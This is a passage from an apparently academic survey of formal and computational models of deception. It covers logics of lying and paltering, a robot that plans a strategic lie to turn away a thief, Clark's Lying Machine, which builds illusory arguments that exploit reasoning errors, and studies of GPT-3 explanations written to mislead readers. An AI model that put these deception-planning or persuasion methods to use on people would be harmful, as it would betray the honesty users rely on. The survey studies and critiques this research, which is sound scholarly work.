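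People also lie about beliefs and knowledge, and telling such a lie can change whether the statement is true. Suppose Ana tells Ben, "The gearbox is sound and you don't believe it." If Ben believes the first half, the second half becomes false. He cannot consistently believe the whole sentence, so a successful lie cannot be defined in general as one the hearer believes. For sentences like this, van Ditmarsch counts the lie as successful if Ben believes the first half.

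A lie can also become true. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* shows this with an old riddle in which two players each receive a whole number, zero or higher, and both know that the numbers are one apart. Here the players are Tess, who has 2, and Theo, who has 3.

1. Tess says truthfully that she does not know Theo's number. This tells him that she does not have 0, since a player with 0 would know that the other had 1.
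2. Theo says that he knows Tess's number. This is a lie, because she could have 2 or 4.
3. Tess thinks that Theo has 1 or 3. With 3, he could not know her number. With 1, he could, because she has just ruled out 0. She believes him, concludes that he has 1, and says that she knows his number. She is sincere but mistaken.
4. Theo now reasons that if Tess had 4, she would have expected him to have 3 or 5, and in neither case could he have known her number. She would not have believed him. So she must have 2.

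Theo now knows Tess's number, as he falsely claimed to, and he learned it from the mistake that his lie caused.

In a second version, Tess opens by lying that she knows Theo's number. Theo has 3, so he can tell this is false, and if he is sceptical he rejects it. Van Ditmarsch observes that Theo now has some reason to think she has 2 rather than 4. If she had 4, she would have known that Theo could not believe her. If she had 2, she might have hoped that he had 1, in which case he would have believed her and concluded that she had 0. The formal model still leaves Theo undecided between 2 and 4, because this inference assumes that Tess would lie only if she had some hope of being believed, and the logic cannot represent what she hopes.

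### From lying to deception

A model of what Ben believes after Ana speaks also lets us define when she has deceived him. Sakama's *A Formal Account of Deception*, published in AAAI's *Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines* (2015), gives such a definition. It builds on van Ditmarsch's announcements and distinguishes deception by lying, by bluffing and by telling the truth. Sakama uses the broad definition of deception, which requires no intention, both there and in *Deception in Epistemic Causal Logic* (2021).

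In van Ditmarsch's notation, one can write the conditions for the three kinds as follows, where p and q are facts about the car:

- By lying: ¬p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ ¬B_b p ∧ [¡_a p]B_b p
- By bluffing: ¬p ∧ ¬(B_a p ∨ B_a ¬p) ∧ ¬B_b p ∧ [¡!_a p]B_b p
- By telling the truth: ¬q ∧ B_a p ∧ ¬B_b q ∧ [!_a p]B_b q

Each formula has the same four parts: a claim is false, Ana has a certain attitude to what she says, Ben does not yet believe the false claim, and he believes it after she speaks. In the third formula, p could be her report on the wheels and q the claim that the gearbox is sound.

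By the derivation above, a lie and a bluff about p succeed under the same condition, that Ben believes B_a p → p. So a buyer who trusts Ana's competence is equally vulnerable to both. Deceiving Ben by telling the truth instead requires him to believe B_a p → q, here "if Ana thinks the wheels are excellent, the gearbox is sound". Ben could protect himself against this deception by giving up that assumption, without doubting anything Ana says.

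The third formula also covers honest mistakes. If Ana wrongly believes that the gearbox is sound and tells Ben so, then p and q are the same sentence and all four parts hold. She has deceived him in the broad sense, though not under D1 or D2, the two philosophical definitions that require an intention. Sakama therefore treats *intentional deception*, in which the speaker means to deceive, as a special case. The hearer must still end up with the false belief, so a failed attempt does not count.

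*Indirect deception* happens when a false belief passes from one person to another. Suppose Ana privately lies to Ben that the gearbox is sound, and Ben believes her and tells his sister. His announcement is truthful because he believes it, and his sister will believe it too if she trusts his judgement. On the broad definition, Ben has deceived her, although he did nothing dishonest. Ana started the chain without ever speaking to the sister. To work out who is to blame, we would need to know whether Ana expected Ben to repeat her lie, and the sequence of announcements does not show this.

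*Self-deception* is harder to model. To deceive herself by lying, Ana would have to believe ¬p, tell herself p, and come to believe p. But van Ditmarsch's operations never change the speaker's arrows, so her beliefs about the gearbox stay the same. If she also came to believe p, she would believe both p and ¬p, which no agent with consistent beliefs can do.

### Leaving out the intention

Van Ditmarsch justifies leaving out the liar's intention by pointing to theories of belief revision, which describe how someone incorporates new information, not why they decided to accept it. Leaving it out also makes the logic much easier to work with, because one can rewrite every formula about the effect of an announcement as a formula about what people believed before it. This is why the condition for a successful lie reduces to something Ben already believes about Ana. A logic that included intentions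 would also need rules for how statements change them.

It also changes which statements count as lies. The denial that Carson's student makes to the dean is not a lie in BIC, but it is one under van Ditmarsch's precondition, and most people also judge it a lie. But an actor who says on stage that a gearbox is sound, while believing that the prop car has none, also meets the precondition.

Leaving out the speaker's intention loses more when the statement is true but misleading. Ana might praise the wheels to distract Ben from the gearbox, or because she is proud of them. The operation and its effects on Ben are the same either way, so the logic cannot distinguish paltering from an innocent remark that happens to mislead.

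The logic does not fully represent who is acting. Van Ditmarsch points out that it cannot distinguish Ana truthfully announcing p from an outsider announcing that Ana believes p.

*On the Logic of Lying* suggests a way to put intention back. Each agent would get a second set of arrows for preferences, alongside the arrows for belief. The two sets must be independent, because people can want something to be true without believing it, and vice versa. The paper mentions where the preference arrows would go but does not use them in its analysis.

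Chow defends leaving intention out by looking at deception from the hearer's side. In Chow's example, Bill tells Alice that whales are mammals, which she thinks is false. She can conclude that he is either malicious or misinformed. She cannot tell which without more information, but she doesn't need to know in order to decide what to think about whales. This defense works for one statement, but whether Alice should trust Bill's next one depends a good deal on whether he is malicious or misinformed. Chow offers a separate logic in which trust changes over time, and notes that trust and misinformation depend on each other.

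### Causes and omissions

Announcement logic has no operation for saying nothing, so if Ana keeps quiet about the gearbox, the model doesn't change. Van Ditmarsch mentions an exception for when everyone knows what a person must do. In a well-known puzzle, children have to step forward once they work out that they have mud on their faces, so a child who knows she is muddy and stays where she is has, in effect, lied. An ordinary private sale has no such rule, but if Ana and Ben both knew that sellers must list every fault on a form, a blank form would amount to a statement that there were none.

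Sakama later replaced announcements with causal rules in *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* (2017), which relates what a speaker says, what each person believes and what is true. The theory calls a statement trustful if it is true and truthful if the speaker believes it. Ana's honest mistake about the gearbox is truthful but untrustful. If her brother has secretly repaired the gearbox, her lie that it is sound is untruthful but trustful.

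The 2021 version applies causal rules to deception. Sakama adds deception by omission, in which the speaker makes no statement, to lying, bluffing and telling the truth. A causal rule can connect Ben's false belief to Ana's silence as well as to her words. This goes further than BIC's definition of withholding, which does not include what Ben ends up thinking.

The causal logic also attaches a time to each belief, which helps it model self-deception. Suppose Ana wants to miss a meeting on Thursday and writes "Friday" in her diary, counting on her bad memory. When she writes it, she believes the meeting is on Thursday. A week later she reads the diary and believes it is on Friday. She has caused herself to have a false belief without ever holding both beliefs at the same time.

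## How can a machine work out what to say in order to deceive?

The logics described so far start from a statement that someone has already chosen. BIC classifies the statement, and announcement logic derives what the hearer believes afterwards. Ana faces the reverse problem. She wants Ben to buy the car, so she has to work out what he would need to believe to buy it, and then what she could say to make him believe it.

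A machine can work out what to say by planning, which in artificial intelligence means starting from a goal and searching for actions that lead to it. Most plans change physical things, such as where a box stands, but a deceptive plan changes what someone else believes, so the planner has to predict how that person will reason.

### Events, times and beliefs

Several models of deceptive planning use the cognitive event calculus (CEC), which Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord built on an older logic called the event calculus. The event calculus represents facts that change over time, called fluents. Once an event starts a fluent, the fluent holds until another event ends it. If a guard picks up a key at nine and hands it to a colleague at noon, a program can derive that the guard has the key at eleven and no longer has it at one.

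CEC adds operators for what agents believe, know, perceive, want, say and intend, each with a time attached. B(a, t, p) means that Ana believes at time t that the gearbox is sound, and S(a, b, t, p) means that she tells Ben so at that time. These operators nest, as they do in BIC. An intention in CEC is always to perform an action at some time, whereas in BIC people intend that a sentence be true.

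CEC attaches times to beliefs, so it avoids BIC's difficulty with speakers who are sure that their lies will work. At ten o'clock, Ana can believe that Ben has no opinion about the gearbox yet, and that by five past he will believe it is sound.

CEC also does without possible worlds. Its designers instead wrote proof rules, each of which derives a formula from others, and tried to keep these steps close to the ones people take. As Fowler and colleagues explain, Licato and Fowler later treated drawing a conclusion as an action an agent can perform, so agents no longer believe everything that follows from their beliefs. That would let Ana hide the fault in forty pages of service records, which she can't do in BIC. Ben could believe every page and never infer that the gearbox is faulty. However, whoever builds the model has to write a rule for every kind of step an agent might take.

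### A scheme from *Breaking Bad*

John Licato tried the calculus on a harder case in *Formalizing Deceptive Reasoning in Breaking Bad*, a paper for the 2015 AAAI symposium on deceptive machines. He set out to represent the reasoning behind one character's scheme in the television series, which is about a chemistry teacher who becomes a drug manufacturer. According to Fowler and colleagues, he showed that CEC can express the layers of belief about belief that the scheme requires, in a form that suits automatic provers. But he had to extend the calculus, because the schemer has to reason nonmonotonically about someone else's nonmonotonic reasoning.

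Suppose Ana is selling Ben a used car and plans to show him a certificate from the garage. She expects him to think that sellers with certificates usually have sound cars, and to conclude that this car is sound. She also expects him to drop that conclusion if he notices that the certificate covers only the wheels. So she has to predict a conclusion that one more fact would overturn, and keep that fact from him.

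Her own prediction of what Ben will conclude is just as provisional, because she assumes that he has not telephoned the garage. If she hears that he has, she must withdraw the prediction and find another plan.

Ordinary proof rules can't represent either withdrawal, nor can the plain conditional in BIC's account of half-truths. Licato's extension lets one agent attribute default assumptions to another, so a planner can look for facts that would spoil the deception.

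### The robot with the key

In *Robotic Misdirection*, Fowler and colleagues worked through a full example of a planned deception. A robot guards a research laboratory at a school. It carries the key, knows the laboratory's members, and has instructions to avoid conflict. A student who means to steal something claims to be a friend of one of the members and asks to be let in. The robot could tell him to leave, but a blunt refusal might make him desperate or violent, so it pretends that it no longer has the key.

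Fowler and colleagues use the term *strategic deception* for getting a victim to do something by giving him a false belief. The deceiver creates this belief by using a second falsehood that leads to it. Further statements can make the second falsehood easier to accept.

| Part of the strategy | In the example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The thief stops asking the robot about the laboratory |
| Main falsehood | The robot does not have the key |
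| Supporting falsehood | The robot gave the key to the building's secretary |
| Backing statement | The secretary needed the key to let students in |

This definition resembles BIC's lie with an objective, but adds the action that the belief is meant to produce. It is narrower than D2, the definition of deception that Fowler and colleagues prefer, because a strategic deceiver must believe the main falsehood is false.

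A deceiver can imply the main falsehood without stating it. Fowler and colleagues imagine someone accused of eating a colleague's ham sandwich who answers, "I'm a vegetarian," and leaves the accuser to infer that the speaker didn't eat it. This gives the accuser no direct denial to check, and being hard to check is one of the qualities Kenneth Forbus recommends in an excuse.

### Choosing a falsehood

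The robot can draw only on a limited set of information, which Fowler and colleagues call the domain. The domain contains the place, the people connected with it, the robot's beliefs about them, and what the robot thinks the thief believes. In the example, the robot believes that the department has a secretary and that the secretary helps students. Without this limit, the robot might search through everything it knows.

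Two rules then discard some of the supporting falsehoods. One removes any that contradict what the thief already believes. If he has just seen the secretary turn students away because she had no key, the story about her won't work. The other removes any that would not lead him to act as the robot wants. If the robot said it had left the key at the front desk and would fetch it in ten minutes, the thief might well believe it, but he would wait. A similar rule removes backing statements that don't make the supporting falsehood more believable.

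These rules only eliminate unusable stories. Fowler and colleagues don't try to rank the rest, so a planner left with ten usable stories would have no basis for picking the one least likely to be found out.

Like van Ditmarsch's sceptical hearer, the thief accepts whatever is consistent with what he already believes. Fowler and colleagues consider credulous hearers hardly worth deceiving, since such hearers believe anything they are told. They also assume that the thief trusts the robot until he catches it in a deception.

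A strategic deception can fail in three ways:

- The story conflicts with the thief's beliefs, and he concludes that the robot is lying.
- The story is consistent with his beliefs, but he rejects it anyway.
- He believes the story and still doesn't do what the robot wanted.

Fowler and colleagues call the thief irrational if he rejects a consistent story, and do not count his refusal against the robot's strategy. This is a strange use of "irrational", because a person who doesn't believe a stranger's account of where a key has gone may simply be careful, and a theory of deception ought to allow for careful people. The last kind of failure, in which the thief fully believes the story but stays by the door, separates strategic deception from the definitions in philosophy, which require only that the victim end up with a false belief.

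### What the prover proved

The first five of the proof's twelve lines are assumptions. The robot intends to deceive the thief and believes that it has the key. Both believe that the thief will stop asking if he thinks the robot has no key. The robot also has a suitable supporting falsehood and a backing statement ready.

From these, the rules derive that the robot wants the thief to have the false belief and intends him to leave it alone. The robot tells him about the secretary. He adopts the belief without needing the backing statement, because nothing he already believes contradicts it. The belief leads him to intend to stop asking, and he stops, so the deception has succeeded.

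Fowler and colleagues then gave the assumptions and the rules to MATR, an automated reasoner made up of small specialised programs, called codelets, that each try to contribute a step. MATR found a proof and drew a diagram of it. The proof shows that if the robot has a good lie and the thief reasons as the rules describe, the lie works. But people wrote the lie; generating falsehoods was outside the paper's scope, and Fowler and colleagues suggest that machine learning might do it better than MATR.

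The rules have other gaps that matter for a real guard. The rule for success requires only that the robot set out to deceive the thief and that he acted as it intended, so it would record a successful deception even if his telephone rang and he left without listening. No rule lets him give up a belief, so he could see that the secretary doesn't have the key and still believe that she does. And because the goal is only that he stops asking the robot, the plan succeeds even if he then questions the secretary.

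A hand-built example like this is still useful, because writing out every assumption helps people notice such gaps. Licato found that CEC needed default reasoning by trying to formalise a particular plot. An example can also show that a set of rules is sufficient for a certain kind of plan. But it gives no evidence that the rules would work on a second problem, or that a person would react like the thief. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that their rules need more examples, including deceptions that fail, and they hoped to test the rules on Mafia, a party game in which players lie about which side they are on.

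### Other ways to model the victim

CEC builds up the victim's view from individual formulas. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms for Deception*, Scott Fahlman's position paper for the same AAAI symposium, proposes starting from whole descriptions of the world. His knowledge base, Scone, can hold several such descriptions at once, which he calls contexts. A new context inherits everything in an existing one except where someone specifies a difference. Ana could keep one context for the car as it is and another for the car as Ben imagines it, which differs only in the gearbox. She would not have to list the thousands of facts the two contexts share, such as that cars have engines and that garages charge money. Contexts make it easy to store what Ben believes, but a planner still needs a way to predict how a remark will change those beliefs.

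In *Modelling deception using theory of mind in multi-agent systems* (2019), Stefan Sarkadi, Alison Panisson and colleagues describe a working agent that uses a model of its target's mind to predict how the target would respond to a message. The model is uncertain, so the agent has to consider that it may have misread its target, whereas Fowler's robot simply has the right beliefs about the thief. Sarkadi and colleagues took ideas from two theories of how people deceive in conversation and explained how to program them in a language for software agents. The targets were other agents, so the work doesn't establish whether the same messages would deceive people.

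### A machine that predicts mistakes

In his 2010 doctoral thesis at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Micah Clark described the Lying Machine, a program that tries to persuade an audience of a given claim by constructing an argument for it. He tested the program on people. The idea goes back to *Persuasion technology through mechanical sophistry* (2008), which proposed having computers generate "illusory arguments", which persuade largely because of known errors in human reasoning.

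Fowler's robot needs to invent a false fact, but the Lying Machine often doesn't, because it can start from true beliefs its audience already holds and mislead them about what follows. BIC can't represent this kind of deception because its agents reason perfectly.

The program described in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (Clark and Bringsjord, 2024) stores its own beliefs about the world separately from its beliefs about what the audience believes. It reasons correctly about its own beliefs. It reasons about the audience's beliefs twice, once by the rules of logic and once by a psychological theory of how people think. It can therefore compare what is true as far as it knows, what the audience ought to conclude, and what they probably will conclude.

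The psychological theory, Philip Johnson-Laird's mental models theory, holds that people reason by imagining the situations in which a sentence would be true, and that they tend to leave out what would be false in those situations. Leaving this out usually saves effort and does no harm, but the theory predicts that it leads to specific mistakes.

One of them concerns a hand of cards. You learn that exactly one of two statements is true:

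- If there is a king in the hand, there is an ace.
- If there is no king in the hand, there is an ace.

There can't be an ace, but most people conclude that there is one, and in some experiments everyone did. One of the two statements has to be false, and an "if … then" statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The second part of both statements is that there is an ace, so whichever statement is false, there is no ace. According to the theory, people make the error because they picture a king with an ace for the first statement and an ace without a king for the other, and both pictures contain an ace.

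The Lying Machine builds steps like this into longer arguments. One of Clark and Bringsjord's examples is an argument that Cindy need not wear a mask. Its first premise is that at least one of two statements is true: "If Cindy has recovered from COVID-19, she poses little threat to others" and "If Cindy has been vaccinated, she poses little threat to others." Its second premise is that she has recovered or been vaccinated, possibly both. So she poses little threat, and people who pose little threat don't need masks.

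The argument sounds right, but Cindy may have recovered without being vaccinated, and perhaps only the statement about vaccination is true. Every premise would then hold, and she could still be a danger to others.

One might object that a reader who already thinks recovery and vaccination both protect people hasn't made a mistake, since they will naturally take both statements as given, and the conclusion then follows. Clark and Bringsjord reply that this reader is relying on beliefs that aren't in the argument, which says only that at least one of the statements is true. They add that Clark had tested arguments with the same structure on neutral subjects, such as playing cards, and these also persuaded people. The reply is convincing for cards, but in the Cindy example the reader's prior opinions and the illusion both lead to the same answer, so that example alone can't show which one persuaded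 the reader.

### Finding the easiest argument

To find an argument, the program builds a network of possible lines of reasoning. Each point in the network is a set of imagined situations, such as the hand with a king and an ace. Each link is a step of reasoning that either combines two sets into a third or reads off something a set already contains. Any route from the audience's beliefs to the desired claim is an argument for that claim.

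The program gives each link a score for how hard people find that step. Steps that require someone to keep many situations in mind, or situations with many details, score higher. The program then searches for the route with the lowest total score. Clark hypothesized that people find an argument more credible when it is easier to follow, so the program can estimate credibility from difficulty. It then selects which steps to state and which to leave for the audience to fill in, and turns the result into English.

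This procedure doesn't require the claim to be false or the argument to be bad. The program will give a valid argument from true premises if that is the most credible one. It will also give an invalid argument for a claim it believes, which leaves the audience with a true belief and a false idea of why it is true. By this field's definitions, that isn't deception about the claim. If the program argues for something it believes false, it is lying as well as misleading its audience about the logic. Clark (2011), in *Mendacity and deception*, describes this as an abuse of common ground, the shared understanding that makes people take an assertion as sincere.

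### Did people believe it?

In two experiments, Clark gave participants short reasoning problems that took several steps. Mental models theory predicts that people will give the logically correct answer to half of the problems and a wrong answer to the other half.

In the first experiment, he divided participants into three groups. One group solved the problems unaided. The other two groups were told that they were grading someone else's answers, and read an argument with each problem. He measured how much less accurate people were on the problems where logic and the theory disagree.

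| What participants received | Mean drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No argument | 22.2 |
| Handwritten arguments that fit neither logic nor the theory | 32.1 |
| Arguments by the Lying Machine | 68.3 |

The drop was significantly larger for readers of the machine's arguments than for either of the other groups, and the more they agreed with the arguments, the larger it was. All the groups were very confident, and confidence bore no relation to accuracy. Clark and Bringsjord write that readers of the machine's arguments chose the answer offered more than twice as often as the others. The figures in the table don't establish that, because they are differences between two accuracy rates, and a difference can double without anyone choosing a particular answer twice as often.

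The comparison with the unaided group is more informative. People fell for some of the illusions on their own, as the theory predicts, and did much worse when a program put the illusion into words.

In the second experiment, participants read two opposing arguments for each problem and chose between them. On the problems where logic and the theory give different answers, one argument was the Lying Machine's and the other was a valid rebuttal. Accuracy still dropped by an average of 54.8 points, which Clark and Bringsjord take as evidence that the illusions persist even when people see the correct reasoning alongside the false argument.

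A preference for the program's wording could also explain Clark's results. The program wrote the valid arguments on the easy problems and the invalid ones on the hard problems, and Clark wrote all the opposing arguments by hand. Participants who merely preferred the program's wording would have been right on the easy problems and wrong on the hard ones, which is the pattern he found. To rule this out, an experiment would have to use the program's wording for both sides.

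The problems were also small and self-contained. Nobody had outside knowledge to check the answer against, or much reason to care about it. Ben has both the knowledge and a reason to care, and he could ask a mechanic.

### Explanations by a language model

The Lying Machine has a detailed model of its audience, but it writes stiff English and needs someone to supply its premises. A large language model can invent supporting statements on almost any subject, the task that Fowler and colleagues left undone. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tests how far such statements mislead people.

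They used GPT-3, an early model that many others have since surpassed. To get an honest explanation, they gave it a news headline and had it complete whichever sentence was correct, "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…". To get a deceptive explanation, they used the incorrect one. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". Given "This is TRUE because…", GPT-3 described a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

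The researchers then selected the most relevant and least repetitive explanations, checked the facts and logic of each, and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. They chose the false conclusions and filtered the results, so the model did not plan the deception or represent its readers.

In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, 589 Americans each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system told them, sometimes wrongly, whether the headline was true, and they could change their answer. About half saw only this verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation. In the researchers' regression, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief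 in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They hadn't registered this comparison in advance, and they suggest that novelty or emotional content might be the reason. A simpler possible reason is that people who already lean towards the right answer have much more room to move when a deceptive explanation contradicts them than when an honest one agrees with them. The comparison therefore can't show that falsehoods are inherently more persuasive than truths.

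The logic of the explanations affected belief, which seems to conflict with Clark's results. Some of the deceptive explanations were invalid, meaning they would not have established the verdict even if true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less after an invalid explanation than after a valid one. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic might protect them.

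But the Lying Machine searches for errors that a theory of reasoning predicts people will miss, whereas GPT-3 produced its errors without selecting for this. Training that helps readers reject a bus tour as proof of an "Abort-a-Palooza" might therefore do little against the card problem, where even people told explicitly that only one of the statements is true conclude that there is an ace.

Scoring well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind did not protect people from the deceptive explanations. People who said they knew more about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. They had rated their own knowledge, however, and the researchers suspect they were overconfident.

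An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), had 1,192 participants and also included trivia. One sample item states that the black box in a plane is black. The researchers coded this statement as true, and they coded as deceptive an explanation by GPT-3 that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are in fact orange, so the researchers would have counted anyone who moved towards the truth after reading that explanation as deceived.

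## How can a listener tell that a true statement is meant to mislead?

Ben has to work backwards from Ana's words to her goal, the reverse of what a planner does. When she tells him that the car's wheels are in excellent condition, a garage inspection would only confirm it, so he needs to find out why she is talking about the wheels.

### Why checking the facts doesn't help

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) argue in *Paltering* that a full lie requires an intent to deceive, a literally false statement, and a listener who ends up with a false impression. The traditional definition does not require the lie to succeed. A palter has the same intent and effect as a full lie, but the statement is true, so checking the facts cannot reveal the deception.

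Schauer and Zeckhauser's examples are mostly everyday ones. A man whose friends know that he makes furniture says "thank you" when one of them admires a desk in his office that he bought in a shop. A bridge player mentions reaching the finals of the World Pairs Championship, but not that a tenth of the pairs did. Advertisers make an envelope look official by printing a government warning about mail tampering on it and leaving off the return address. Schauer and Zeckhauser also include people who look like a celebrity and don't correct those who mistake them for one. BIC's half-truth would not cover this last case, because it requires the speaker to communicate something.

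Palterers can also defend themselves when challenged. Ana can say that she was only talking about the wheels and that Ben misunderstood. Schauer and Zeckhauser reason that because paltering is easy, hard to prove and rarely punished, it is probably more common than lying and does more harm in total. They present this as a conjecture and have no count of palters to support it.

Ben could protect himself by distrusting everything, but he would then reject honest messages too. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a society in which 5 percent of messages are palters. Someone who believes everything is misled by 5 percent of messages. Someone who rejects anything that might be a palter is never misled, but Schauer and Zeckhauser assume that this person also rejects a tenth of the honest messages, or 9.5 percent of all messages. If 10 percent of messages are palters, the two error rates are 10 percent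 and 9 percent.

If being misled and doubting an honest seller cost Ben the same, he should believe everyone in the more honest society and be suspicious in the other. But if being misled costs him more than 1.9 times as much, as it easily could with a faulty gearbox, he should be suspicious in both.

Their preferred remedy is reputation. One misleading remark may be innocent, so gossip about it should damage the speaker's reputation only slightly, but the damage from several such remarks should add up. This works well among people who deal with each other repeatedly. But Ben will probably buy only one car from Ana, so he has to judge her from a single conversation.

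### Keeping track of other minds

Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, and Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, asked what a program would have to represent to tell that a true statement is meant to mislead. *Recognizing Deception* (Bridewell and Isaac 2011) described a framework for following conversations in which someone may be lying. *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell 2014) extended it to other kinds of deception and named it FIDE, the Framework for Identifying Deceptive Entities.

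In FIDE, Ben has a model of himself that contains his goals and his beliefs about the world. His beliefs include a model of Ana, with her beliefs and goals as he sees them. This model of Ana can contain another model of Ben, which represents what she thinks he believes or what she wants him to believe. The nesting can go as deep as the situation requires.

Ben's model of Ana inherits all his beliefs by default, but not his goals, so he stores only the differences, much as in Fahlman's contexts. If he believes that the wheels are worn and thinks that she believes they are excellent, he adds her belief to the model, which stops it from inheriting his. He can also record that she doesn't know, using FIDE's operator ig. If w stands for "the wheels are excellent", B_b B_a ig(w) means that Ben believes Ana doesn't know whether they are. FIDE can't represent a seller who has never realised that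 she doesn't know, because it assumes that people know what they are ignorant of.

Possible-worlds models begin with every possibility and rule some out. Bridewell and Isaac wanted a system that could keep pace with a conversation, so they add beliefs to a model only as those beliefs come up.

### Motives that outrank the truth

FIDE assumes by default that everyone has the goal of saying only what they believe. Isaac and Bridewell call this goal T, and it corresponds to Grice's rule about truth. If a person ranks another goal above T, that other goal is an *ulterior motive*.

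An ulterior motive does not have to be secret. Ben knows that Ana wants to sell the car. An honest seller would want to sell it too, but would rather lose the sale than break the norm. A speaker with an ulterior motive may also be telling the truth. In one of Isaac and Bridewell's examples, a patient says he is in severe pain and asks for the painkiller Vicodin because he plans to sell it illegally, but he may really be in pain.

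FIDE defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, made by someone with an ulterior motive. This avoids the dispute over whether liars must intend to deceive. Wanting the listener to believe the statement is one such motive, and it usually serves a further one. In Carson's example, a student denies cheating to a dean who already knows he cheated. The denial is not a lie in BIC, but it is in FIDE because the student believes he cheated and ranks avoiding punishment above telling the truth.

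The definition works less well for a palterer who refuses to lie. Suppose Ana would never say anything she believes is false, even to sell the car, but is happy to mislead Ben with true remarks. She never ranks the sale above T, so by FIDE's definition she has no ulterior motive, and her praise of the wheels counts as sincere. To detect her motive, FIDE would need another norm that she ranks below the sale, such as Grice's rule about being informative.

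Isaac and Bridewell mention adding more of Grice's rules as future work. Their later essay, *Reasoning About Deceit*, describes several standing norms, including being truthful, polite, brief and relevant. People normally satisfy as many of these norms as they can, and they deceive when an ulterior motive takes priority over them.

### What might Ana be doing?

Isaac and Bridewell classify statements that the listener believes are false. In their main example, Pratt, an office worker, says a colleague won promotion by flattering the boss, but his listener, Jones, believes the colleague earned it. Jones has to decide what Pratt really thinks and whether he has an ulterior motive. In the car example, suppose the wheels look worn to Ben when Ana calls them excellent.

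| What Ben thinks Ana believes | If she has an ulterior motive | If she has none |
|---|---|---|
| The wheels are worn | Lying | A slip of the tongue |
| She has no idea | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| The wheels are excellent | Paltering | An honest mistake |

They add another category, *pandering*, which means saying something because the listener wants to hear it. Their example is a politician who tells a fundraising rally in Detroit that Michigan has beautiful trees. He is pandering if he says it because he thinks the audience wants him to believe it, regardless of whether he or the audience likes the trees.

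Ana would be pandering if Ben had been admiring the wheels and she agreed in order to please him. If G stands for a goal, the pattern is B_b B_a G_b B_a w, which means that Ben believes that Ana believes that Ben wants her to believe that the wheels are excellent. This pattern is distinctive enough that a program could have a special rule for it. Bullshit has no such pattern, because a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true could make it for almost any reason.

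*Reasoning About Deceit* also explains why a listener needs these categories, using the example of a used-car seller who praises the wheels. How Ben reads the remark affects what he should believe about the wheels, what he should ask next and whether he should buy the car.

| How Ben reads the remark | What he can conclude about the wheels | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | They are probably poor | Inspect them and doubt her other claims |
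| Bullshit | Nothing | Ask a mechanic, since Ana doesn't know |
| Palter | They are probably fine | Ask about the parts she hasn't mentioned |
| Pandering | Nothing | Ask questions that don't reveal what he hopes to hear |
| Honest mistake | They are poor, and she doesn't realise it | Show her the damage |

A direct question is especially useful against a palter. If Ben asks whether the gearbox works, Ana has to admit the fault, tell a lie he can check, or visibly avoid the question.

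A listener doesn't always need to identify the exact category of deception. An emergency doctor who concludes that a patient is lying to get Vicodin can refuse to prescribe it without knowing why the patient wants it. A family doctor may need to know whether the patient is an addict, who needs treatment, or a dealer.

### What would make Ben suspicious?

A listener can't observe an ulterior motive directly, so he has to infer it as the best explanation of what he does observe. In an example from *Reasoning About Deceit*, Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair tells him he is the best. Will auditions for a television talent show, and the judges laugh until they cry. Either Alistair can't recognise good singing or he was being polite. If Alistair shows good taste in music at other times, politeness is the better explanation.

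The 2011 paper describes such an inference in more detail. A patient tells an emergency doctor that he has a terrible headache, that he is allergic to Tylenol, and that Vicodin helped last time. But Vicodin contains a narcotic and acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol. If the doctor believes everything he says, she will conclude that he is allergic to the drug he is requesting.

This contradiction leads her to look for a motive, and she finds one, since Vicodin can intoxicate people and Tylenol can't. She then moves the patient's claims out of her own beliefs and into her model of what he wants her to believe, so she can think about them without accepting them. She may then recommend a rehabilitation clinic.

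If the patient had instead said that he was allergic to Advil and wanted Motrin, he would have contradicted himself in the same way, because both contain ibuprofen. But neither drug is a narcotic, so the doctor would see no obvious motive for deception and could conclude that he was confused. Bridewell and Isaac require both a contradiction and a motive because a listener who suspected everyone with a possible motive would be paranoid.

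Palters often don't contradict anything the listener believes. Ana's praise of the wheels is true and consistent with everything Ben believes, so nothing prompts him to look for her motive. The framework can describe his state of mind once he suspects her, but it doesn't explain how he would come to suspect her.

The table of categories has a related limitation, because it tracks beliefs about only one claim, while a palter involves at least two, the true statement and the false conclusion. In Isaac and Bridewell's version of the office story, Pratt palters by truthfully mentioning that the colleague flattered the boss, knowing that the promotion was deserved. Fitting this into the table requires separating what Pratt literally says from what he suggests. BIC's formula for a half-truth represents the statement and the conclusion separately, but it doesn't cover how a listener would discover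 the speaker's intention.

Isaac and Bridewell suggest that in many situations listeners can simplify the task by ignoring slips, ignorance and paltering. This may be reasonable in casual conversation at work, but paltering is the possibility Ben most needs to consider.

FIDE is a proposal for representing deception, and the papers don't report a working program. The 2011 paper says the obvious next steps are to implement the framework and connect it to an inference system. The 2014 paper gives a rough method for inferring people's mental states but leaves the rules for later.

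### Judging truthfulness with rules

Tran Cao Son, Enrico Pontelli and Marcello Balduccini approached the listener's problem through logic programming in *Reasoning about Truthfulness of Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, a paper AAAI published from the 2015 symposium. In answer set programming, a programmer writes facts and rules that can have exceptions, and a program called a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. The exceptions make the method suitable for nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions.

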